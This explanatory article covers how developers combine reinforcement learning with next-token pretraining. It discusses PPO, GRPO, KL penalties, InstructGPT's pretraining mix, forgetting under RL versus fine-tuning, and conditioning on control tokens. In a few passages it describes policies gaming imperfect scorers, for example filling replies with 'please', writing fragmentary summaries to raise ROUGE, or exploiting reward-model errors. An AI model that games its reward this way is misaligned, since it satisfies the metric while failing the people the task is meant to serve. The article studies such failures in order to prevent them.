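# Combining reinforcement learning with next-token pretraining, and the alternative of conditioning on control tokens

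## Background: next-token prediction, reinforcement learning, and two ways of joining them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers train such models in two ways. In next-token prediction, the network processes existing text, and each update raises the probability of the token that came next. In reinforcement learning, the network writes text, a scorer outside the network rates it, and each update makes high-scoring text more likely. Most current models go through both, one after the other. Developers can also combine them, either by training on a weighted sum of the two signals, or by adding the score to the text as an extra token and training with next-token prediction alone.

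Suppose a company wants a model to answer its customers politely. It has a large archive of past replies, 70% polite and 30% rude, and a scorer that gives a polite reply 1 and a rude reply 0.

### The next-token loss

For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.6. Pretraining lowers this sum over an enormous body of text.

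A model achieves the lowest possible loss by reproducing the training distribution. Suppose each reply is a single choice between polite and rude. If a fraction $q$ of the archive is polite and the model gives politeness probability $p$, the average loss is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its slope is zero only at the minimum, $p = q$. Here $q = 0.7$, so the best model of this archive is polite 70% of the time, and a larger network or longer training only brings a model closer to 70%. The loss contains no term for whether a reply is good. It does preserve variety, since a model that stopped producing some kind of reply would incur a high loss each time that kind appeared in the data.

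### Policy, reward and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy. It gives output $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ after prompt $x$. A scorer assigns the output a reward $R(x,y)$, and training aims to maximise the average reward over the policy's own outputs, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$.

The scorer returns a bare number, with no indication of how the parameters should change to improve it. The policy gradient gets round this with an identity from calculus, $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the slope of an average into an average of slopes that sampling can estimate. The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, uses

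$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $b(x)$ is a baseline, such as the policy's average reward on that prompt. The difference $R - b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better the output did than the policy's average. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise in its estimate. For the company's model the baseline starts at 0.7, so a polite reply has an advantage of 0.3 and a rude one −0.7. Without the baseline, a rude reply would score 0 and produce no update.

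The factor $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ also appears in the gradient of the next-token loss. A policy-gradient step is therefore a next-token step on text the model wrote, with each sample multiplied by its advantage. If every multiplier is 1 and the text comes from the training corpus, the step is ordinary next-token training. The two signals are easy to add because they share this form.

Their optima are very different, though. The polite model's expected reward is its share of polite replies, so the maximum is at 100%. If all polite replies score 1, a model that uses a thousand phrasings gets the same expected reward as one that always uses the same phrasing. If one phrasing scores slightly higher than the rest, expected reward is highest when the model always uses that phrasing. The loss of variety as training moves toward such a policy is called distribution collapse.

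### What PPO and GRPO add

Sampling text from a large model takes a lot of compute, so developers prefer to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that generated the batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it clips that ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token with a positive advantage had probability 10%, the objective stops increasing that probability once it passes 12%. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that without a constraint, maximising the ratio-weighted objective would produce an excessively large policy update. The clip limits how far the policy moves on each batch, but not how far it moves in total over thousands of batches.

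PPO's second addition is a value function, usually another copy of the language model, which predicts at every token the reward still to come and so supplies a finer baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that extra network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

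The reward can simply be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the four answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

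Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the division biases training towards questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, because rewards on those questions vary little and dividing by a small number inflates the advantages. Some researchers leave the division out, but Lambert says this weakens the signal from hard questions where only a few samples succeed, and those may be the most useful ones.

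### KL divergence in both directions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree. The average runs over outcomes of $P$, the distribution named first, so swapping the two changes the answer. Let $D$ be the archive, 70% polite, and let the policy $\pi$ become steadily more polite:

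| Policy's share of polite replies | Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi)$ | Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 99% | 0.778 | 0.309 |
| 99.99% | 2.152 | 0.356 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.357 |

Forward KL grows without limit because the policy gives almost no probability to the rude replies that make up 30% of the archive. Reverse KL levels off because it averages over the policy's own replies, and the policy doesn't write rude ones. Reverse KL becomes large in the opposite situation, when the policy often writes replies that are rare in the archive.

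Next-token training belongs to the forward direction. The average loss on data from $D$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\sum_y D(y)\log\pi(y) = H(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first part, $H(D)$, is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the data are. At 90% politeness, the loss is 0.765, the sum of the entropy (0.611) and the divergence (0.154). Changing the model doesn't affect the entropy, so lowering the next-token loss is the same as lowering the forward KL from the data.

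The KL penalty uses the reverse direction. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train the policy $\pi$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The training code estimates the KL term using only the policy's own samples, by comparing each sample's log-probability under the two models. In his lecture slides, Lambert ties the direction to the source of the samples, with data giving forward KL and the model's own outputs giving reverse KL when the penalty is applied.

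A penalty on departure from the reference and a next-token loss on ordinary text both restrain the policy, but the table suggests that they are different safeguards. A policy that abandons rude replies altogether has a reverse KL of 0.357, while its forward KL is infinite. The penalty is also optional, and Lambert reports that many developers switched it off as training moved from human preferences to checkable answers.

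### The usual order of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by further training the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

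That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token loss to chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. A policy-gradient algorithm then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly, so the developer can do without the reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and many recent models go through it after the other stages or in place of some of them.

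Gains from the later stages can be large. In a comparison compiled by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 scores 39.2 on AIME 2024, a secondary-school mathematics competition, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT, scores 71.0. Their survey treats it as an open question how far reinforcement learning extends a model's reasoning beyond what it learned in pretraining.

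In the standard sequence, the reinforcement learning stage does not include the text loss. If an update raises the reward but damages the model's French, the objective penalizes the damage only if the reward depends on French or the KL penalty captures the change in the policy's own outputs.

### Adding the gradients, or labelling the text

The first route puts the text loss back. At each step the model writes replies, the scorer rates them, and the training code computes a policy gradient. The code then draws a batch of existing text, computes the next-token gradient on it, and adds the two with a mixing weight $\lambda$:

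$$g=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Suppose the text is the company's own archive and the model starts at 70% politeness. At that point the text gradient averages zero, so the reward gradient raises the share of polite replies. Above 70%, training on the archive's rude replies starts to lower the share, and training settles at the equilibrium, where the two gradients cancel. If the text is an encyclopedia instead, training on it does little to counteract politeness directly. It acts through the parameters that both tasks share and mostly preserves the model's knowledge and grammar. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, used general text this way in a method called PPO-ptx.

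The second route, conditional training, uses the ordinary next-token loss and no policy gradient. The company runs its scorer over the archive once and places a control token before each reply to mark it as polite or rude. A control token is a token in the context that indicates a property of the text that follows. The model then trains on the labelled archive, and at generation the company supplies the polite token. Chat models already depend on something similar, since special tokens in their input mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

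The optimum follows from the first result above, applied separately to each label. After the polite token, an ideal model reproduces the distribution of polite replies in the archive:

$$p(y\mid\text{polite})=\frac{p(y)\,p(\text{polite}\mid y)}{p(\text{polite})}.$$

If 60% of the polite replies in the archive are short apologies and 40% are longer explanations, the model's polite replies will have the same split. Keeping the rude replies in the training data, instead of deleting them, also teaches the model about the company's products and about English. But an ideal model of this kind is only as polite as the polite part of the archive, whereas training with a policy gradient can produce replies that no employee ever wrote. Anyone who can supply the token for rude replies can also still get them from the model.

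Which route serves the company better depends on several things the formulas so far don't settle. On the first route, somebody has to choose $\lambda$, which matters only because it affects where training settles and how much French, arithmetic or general knowledge the model has lost by then. Conditional training has no such weight, but the token may have too little effect on the model's output. The model's outputs may become less varied when the reward favours one phrasing, and this is less likely under a loss that penalises every omission.

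The scorer may also be wrong. If it only counts occurrences of "please", training with a policy gradient can teach the model to fill whole replies with the word. A model trained on the scorer's labels learns from the same mistake, but its polite replies stay close to ones that employees sent.

When rewards depend partly on luck, the policy gradient has the advantage. Suppose the company replaces its scorer with customers' star ratings. A plain reply always gets four stars, while a joke gets five from half the customers and one from the rest. The policy gradient favours the plain reply, because it averages four stars and the joke averages three. A model trained on replies labelled with their ratings and given the five-star token will tell jokes, because only jokes received five stars. Decision Transformer has the same problem, because it chooses actions by conditioning on a desired total reward.

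## InstructGPT: adding pretraining gradients to reinforcement learning

Researchers in translation and summarisation added a next-token loss to reinforcement learning some years before InstructGPT. Their rewards were automatic scores of how many words an output shared with a human reference.

### Mixed losses in translation and summarisation

Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained a network on translated sentence pairs with the next-token loss alone. That loss does not include BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, which counts short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. It also gives the network no practice with its own mistakes, because every target sentence in the data is correct. They therefore continued training with reinforcement learning, in which the network sampled 15 translations of each sentence. The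 reward for each translation was its score on a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences, minus the average score of the 15. To stabilise this stage, they added the next-token objective, with a weight of 0.017, to the reinforcement learning objective.

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German. With eight English–French models combined, it raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, scoring translations from 0 to 6, gave an average of 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. The ratings may have failed to improve because the raters judged only 500 examples and the gain in BLEU was small, but Wu and colleagues also suspected a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

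Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, tested what the next-token term contributes. Their network summarised news articles, and the reward was ROUGE-L, one of a family of scores for overlap with a reference summary. A network can raise its ROUGE score without writing anything more readable. Paulus and colleagues expected the next-token loss to counter this, since it rewards text that looks like human writing. They minimised

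$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{next-token}},\qquad \gamma = 0.9984,$$

and had five people rate each of 100 summaries for readability and relevance on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

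Reinforcement learning alone produced the highest ROUGE scores, but its summaries were the worst. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." yet has a ROUGE-1 score of 50, against 44 for the mixed model's summary of the same article. The mixed model's summary is written in whole sentences, but it wrongly refers to eleven races in Bahrain.

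Dividing the mixed loss by $\gamma$ gives the next-token term a weight of only about 0.0016 relative to the reward, but Paulus and colleagues chose $\gamma$ to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) attributes the high $\gamma$ to ROUGE's faults and reports that a better reward led to a lower $\gamma$. But a new reward can also have a different scale, so the size of a mixing weight is poor evidence of how much the next-token term matters.

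Both of these systems did their next-token training on reference answers to the same task they used for reinforcement learning, so the next-token and reward gradients both adjusted how the model translated or summarized. InstructGPT's next-token training used text from the pretraining corpus, which had no direct connection with the answers that the reward model scored.

### The combined objective

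Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from OpenAI's GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked model outputs. A 6-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO then trained the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

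Here $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after SFT. Ouyang and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the mixing weight $\lambda$. They call models trained with $\lambda = 0$ "PPO" and those trained with the pretraining term "PPO-ptx". "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

The difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a one-point difference means a 73% chance that the labeler prefers it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own answers average zero.

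The KL penalty is in the same unit, and its coefficient $\beta$ is 0.02. It is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Suppose the policy writes a 100-token answer and gives each token twice the probability that the SFT model gave it. The penalty is then $0.02 \times 100 \times \log 2$, or about 1.39 points. For this answer to score as well overall as one with no penalty, the reward model must give it four-to-one odds of being preferred over the other.

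### What happens in one step

At each iteration, the policy answers 512 prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the training code subtracts the KL charge token by token. It then splits the batch at random into eight minibatches of 64 answers and does the following for each one:

1. It computes the PPO gradient on the 64 answers, with the clip at 0.2, and stores it in a buffer.
2. It computes the next-token gradient on randomly drawn pretraining text, multiplies it by 27.8, and adds it to the same buffer.
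3. The optimiser updates the parameters once, using the sum.

Adding the gradients before the update matters because the optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradient it receives. If each signal had its own Adam optimiser, this rescaling would cancel most of the effect of multiplying the pretraining gradients by 27.8.

Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining passages for every answer, or 512 per minibatch. The full run had 256,000 answers, so it took 500 iterations and 4,000 updates, and used about two million passages. There were only about 31,000 different prompts, so the policy answered each one roughly eight times.

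With the weight fixed at 27.8, a higher ratio means more pretraining passages and so a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. Ouyang and colleagues found that with a ratio of four, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. A ratio of 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long. They compromised on a ratio of eight, which still doubled the training time compared with PPO alone. Even so, training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

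Ouyang and colleagues also used pretraining text one stage earlier. They trained PPO's starting model for two passes over the contractors' answers, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They also tried 0% and 50%, and 10% gave the best results, though they thought the final models were not very sensitive to this choice.

### The alignment tax and its repair

Ouyang and colleagues added the pretraining term because their first models had become worse at tasks that GPT-3 did well. They call this decline an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to do what people prefer reduces some of its other abilities. They worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to keep using unaligned models.

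The damage is clearest on four tests. SQuADv2 contains questions about a paragraph, including some that the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a passage. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a description. The fourth test is translation from French to English. A few-shot prompt includes solved examples, unlike a zero-shot prompt. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models.

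| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
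| | zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

With few-shot prompts, the pretraining mix recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the PPO-ptx model outperformed GPT-3. The weakest result is zero-shot DROP, where PPO lost more than 14 points and the mix restored about two. Most of that loss may have come before reinforcement learning began, since a model with SFT alone scores only 15.79 on the same test. This evidence is weak because the SFT model in the table is a separate baseline, trained for 16 passes over the contractors' answers.

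Ouyang and colleagues report that mixing in pretraining gradients did not change labelers' preferences much, although the resulting PPO-ptx models did slightly worse at the larger sizes on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

The mix made the models less truthful on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the smallest size, PPO gave true answers to 54.6% of the questions, PPO-ptx to 29.7% and GPT-3 to 31.2%. In the largest size the gap was narrower, at 75.5% for PPO and 71.2% for PPO-ptx. These figures come from automatic graders, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge had overstated the gains of their PPO models, so the true gap may be smaller. One would expect a gap in this direction, since the pretraining term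 raises the probability of internet text, including the misconceptions in it. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the mix can bring back undesirable behaviour found in the pretraining data, and they suggest filtering that data.

### Why a stronger KL penalty was the weaker remedy

Strengthening the KL penalty would have been a simpler fix, since the objective already contained one and it needs no extra data. Ouyang and colleagues tested both fixes on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, varying one coefficient at a time.

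Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered once the mixing weight $\lambda$ reached about 20. The reward on held-out prompts fell as $\lambda$ increased, but human ratings hardly changed. The final value was 27.8, which worked for all three model sizes.

In the other sweep, they set $\lambda$ to zero and raised $\beta$, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at $\beta = 2.0$, a hundred times the usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. They concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical for keeping the model's abilities.

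The two terms cover different text, which explains much of this. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's answers to customers' prompts, and more than 96% of the prompt dataset was in English, so damage confined to the model's French barely changes the penalty, however large $\beta$ is. A large $\beta$ does penalize every change in the answers to customers, which reinforcement learning is supposed to change. Raising $\beta$ therefore reduces the reward a lot and does little to protect abilities that the prompts don't cover.

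The pretraining term covers a far wider range of text. If the model becomes worse at predicting the French or the tables of figures in GPT-3's corpus, the next-token loss rises. Minimising this loss also minimises forward KL, which penalises giving low probability to text that occurs in the data far more heavily than reverse KL does.

The KL penalty was still needed after the pretraining term was added. With that term in place, Ouyang and colleagues still got poor human ratings at $\beta = 0$ and at $\beta = 2$, and the best values were between 0.01 and 0.02. A policy can exploit the reward model on customers' prompts while still predicting web pages well. Only the KL penalty directly discourages this, so the result of training depends on both coefficients.

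Mixing in pretraining gradients also made training more stable, which agrees with the reason Wu and colleagues gave for their mixed objective. Without the mix, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged, while PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate. Some forgetting still occurred with longer training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

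### Later uses of the term

Some later projects kept the PTX term but computed it on different text. OpenAI had GPT-3's pretraining data, but most outside researchers don't have the pretraining data for the models they train. *Safe RLHF* (2023) copies the InstructGPT objective but computes the PTX loss on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that process images, also substitutes an SFT dataset because the pretraining data is inaccessible.

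With this substitution, the next-token loss on instructions and answers helps the model keep writing good answers to instructions, but it preserves abilities such as French or arithmetic only as far as the dataset contains them. In that respect the loss resembles the mixed losses of 2016 and 2017 more than it resembles PPO-ptx, because the text and the reward concern the same kind of output.

Both projects are research systems, so they are weak evidence of what large developers do. There is also an opposite tendency to train with fewer restraints. For example, Lambert observes that many developers switched off the KL penalty for checkable tasks. Several experiments from 2025 suggest that training on these tasks may need less protection than InstructGPT did.

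### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under SFT and under reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, in separate runs on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

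A method that learns less may also forget less, so comparing a single run of each method could be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and, for each method, found the best retention at each level of performance on the new task. For the language models, they measured retention on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and the programming test HumanEval. As performance on the new task improved, scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a large drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

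They then found a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods: $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence of the trained model $\pi$ from the base model $\pi_0$, averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can measure it without any data from the old tasks. The size of the weight changes, the sparsity of the updates and the rank of the gradients all failed as predictors.

The cleanest evidence comes from a toy problem in which Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose the network labels an image of a 4 as "4" 60% of the time, as "8" 10% of the time and as an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both even labels, but the network produces "4" more often, so "4" gets most of the reinforcement. If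 an SFT dataset happens to label every even digit "8", the network has to change much more to fit it. Both methods can reach full accuracy, but reinforcement learning tends towards a solution near the starting point, which is the tendency the paper's title refers to.

In this toy problem, a quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing. For the language models it explained 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy measurements.

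If forgetting depends on distance from the base network, SFT on the right labels should do as well as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the base network, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting.

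Another proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad answers, whereas SFT only raises the probability of chosen ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a version of REINFORCE that makes no negative updates. It still moved the model less than SFT did, so they credit training on the model's own current outputs, known as on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and rules out the KL penalty and the method of estimating advantages as the main cause. In its experiments, SFT on text sampled once from the initial model was not enough, but fresh samples at every pass over the data reduced forgetting substantially.

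### When a mix is still needed

InstructGPT is hard to reconcile with these findings. PPO trains on the policy's own outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues also used a KL penalty, yet their largest PPO model lost 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2. It did worse than the SFT-only model on SQuADv2, DROP and translation.

The type of reward may explain the difference. With a reward of 1 or 0, the policy gradient shrinks towards zero once the model answers correctly nearly every time. A learned reward model has no fixed maximum score, so the policy can keep raising its score by moving further from where it began. Reinforcement learning may favour the nearest of several equally good policies, but with a learned reward model the higher-scoring policies can all be far away. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two experiments also differ in model size and range of prompts.

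The KL sweep is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference on the training prompts. If divergence on those prompts determines forgetting, $\beta = 2.0$ should have prevented most of it. One possible reason it didn't is that the penalty uses reverse KL, while the measure in *RL's Razor* averages over the base model's outputs. Another is that the policy in the sweep started from a model that SFT had already moved away from GPT-3. A third is that the relationship holds for narrow tasks but not when one run covers everything customers ask for.

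Unrestrained reinforcement learning can also go wrong outside chat. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a model that learned to play Minecraft from online videos and then improved through reinforcement learning. Without a KL term tying it to the pretrained policy, the model obtained only items from early in the game, such as logs, planks and sticks. Adding the KL term was enough, and the researchers did not need to mix the original videos into the reinforcement learning stage.

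A pretraining mix is therefore easiest to justify when the reward comes from a learned model, training is long, and the developer wants to keep abilities that the prompts rarely exercise. It is harder to justify for a short run on one checkable skill, where the 3-billion-parameter models kept their other abilities with no mix and no penalty. An unsure developer can track the divergence from the base model during training and run a few old benchmarks, which takes much less compute than doubling the training time. Those benchmarks should cover abilities the prompts leave out, since translation from French was among the abilities that suffered most in InstructGPT.

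## What the weighting converges to

Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's two coefficients by experiment. In a simplified setting, where the policy can give any probability to any output and training continues until the weighted signals cancel, calculus gives the end point of training directly. For a single prompt, let $p(y)$ be the reference model's probability for output $y$, $r(y)$ the reward, and $\pi(y)$ the trained policy's probability.

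### Three objectives and where they settle

Probabilities sum to one, so training can only raise one output's probability by lowering others. At the optimum, no such exchange improves the objective, so every output with nonzero probability must have the same gain per unit of added probability. The Lagrange multiplier $c$ is that common gain. We find it by subtracting $c\,(\sum_y \pi(y)-1)$ from the objective and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero.

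With reward alone, the objective is $\sum_y \pi(y)r(y)$, and its derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r(y)$. Outputs with different rewards can't all have a derivative equal to $c$, so the output with the highest reward gets all the probability. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any division of the probability among them is optimal.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this distribution collapse as a flaw in the objective. It illustrates the collapse with a 2021 experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, in which a language model received a reward of 1 if its text contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences qualify, and repeating the word earns nothing extra, yet the trained model wrote "Paris" as often as it could, with very little variety. A varied mix of Paris sentences would also score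 1, but nothing in the objective favors variety.

Subtracting $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the reference changes the condition to

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}-\beta=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z=\sum_y p(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

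Now replace the penalty with a next-token term, $\lambda\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)$, where $\lambda$ is the mixing weight and $p$ is the distribution of outputs in the data. Using the same $p$ as before amounts to assuming that the data are samples from the reference model. The condition becomes

$$r(y)+\lambda\,\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{\lambda\,p(y)}{c-r(y)}.$$

Here $c$ must lie above the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative. As $c$ rises from that point, the sum of the probabilities falls from infinity towards zero, so the sum equals 1 at exactly one value of $c$.

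### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with two possible outputs, the good one has reward 1 and a reference probability of 0.1, and the bad one has reward 0 and a reference probability of 0.9.

Under the KL penalty, the odds of the good output start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that factor is 7.39, so the good output has probability $7.39/(7.39+9) = 0.45$. With the next-token term and $\lambda = 0.5$, the probabilities sum to one when $0.05/(c-1)+0.45/c=1$. This gives $c = 1.0854$, so the good output has probability $0.05/0.0854 = 0.59$.

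| Coefficient | Good output, KL penalty | Bad output, KL penalty | Good output, next-token term | Bad output, next-token term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.911 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | about $3\times10^{-43}$ | 0.991 | 0.009 |

With a coefficient of 0.5, the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference than the next-token term does, but at 0.1 it barely constrains the policy. As the coefficients shrink, the probability of the bad output falls exponentially under the KL penalty, but only in proportion to $\lambda$ under the next-token term. The next-token term therefore makes it harder to eliminate a kind of output, but it also helps preserve what the developer wants to keep when the reward undervalues it.

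*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action nonzero probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty does too, and concludes that the policy can't collapse onto a few actions. The proof is correct, but the policy can still collapse in practice, because a model will never actually produce an output with probability $10^{-43}$.

The two terms differ in how strongly they counteract an output becoming rare. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) writes each penalty as a change to the advantage of a sampled token. Let $x$ be the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and $\eta$ the strength of the penalty. Forward KL adds $\eta/x$ to the advantage, and reverse KL subtracts $\eta(\log x+1)$. For a token that has fallen to a hundredth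 of its reference probability, forward KL adds $100\eta$ and reverse KL adds only $3.6\eta$. For a token that has become ten times as likely, forward KL still adds $0.1\eta$, while reverse KL subtracts $3.3\eta$. According to the paper, forward KL restrains the tokens a policy overuses too weakly and reverse KL restrains them too strongly. It favours the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two.

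### Documents and prompts are different contexts

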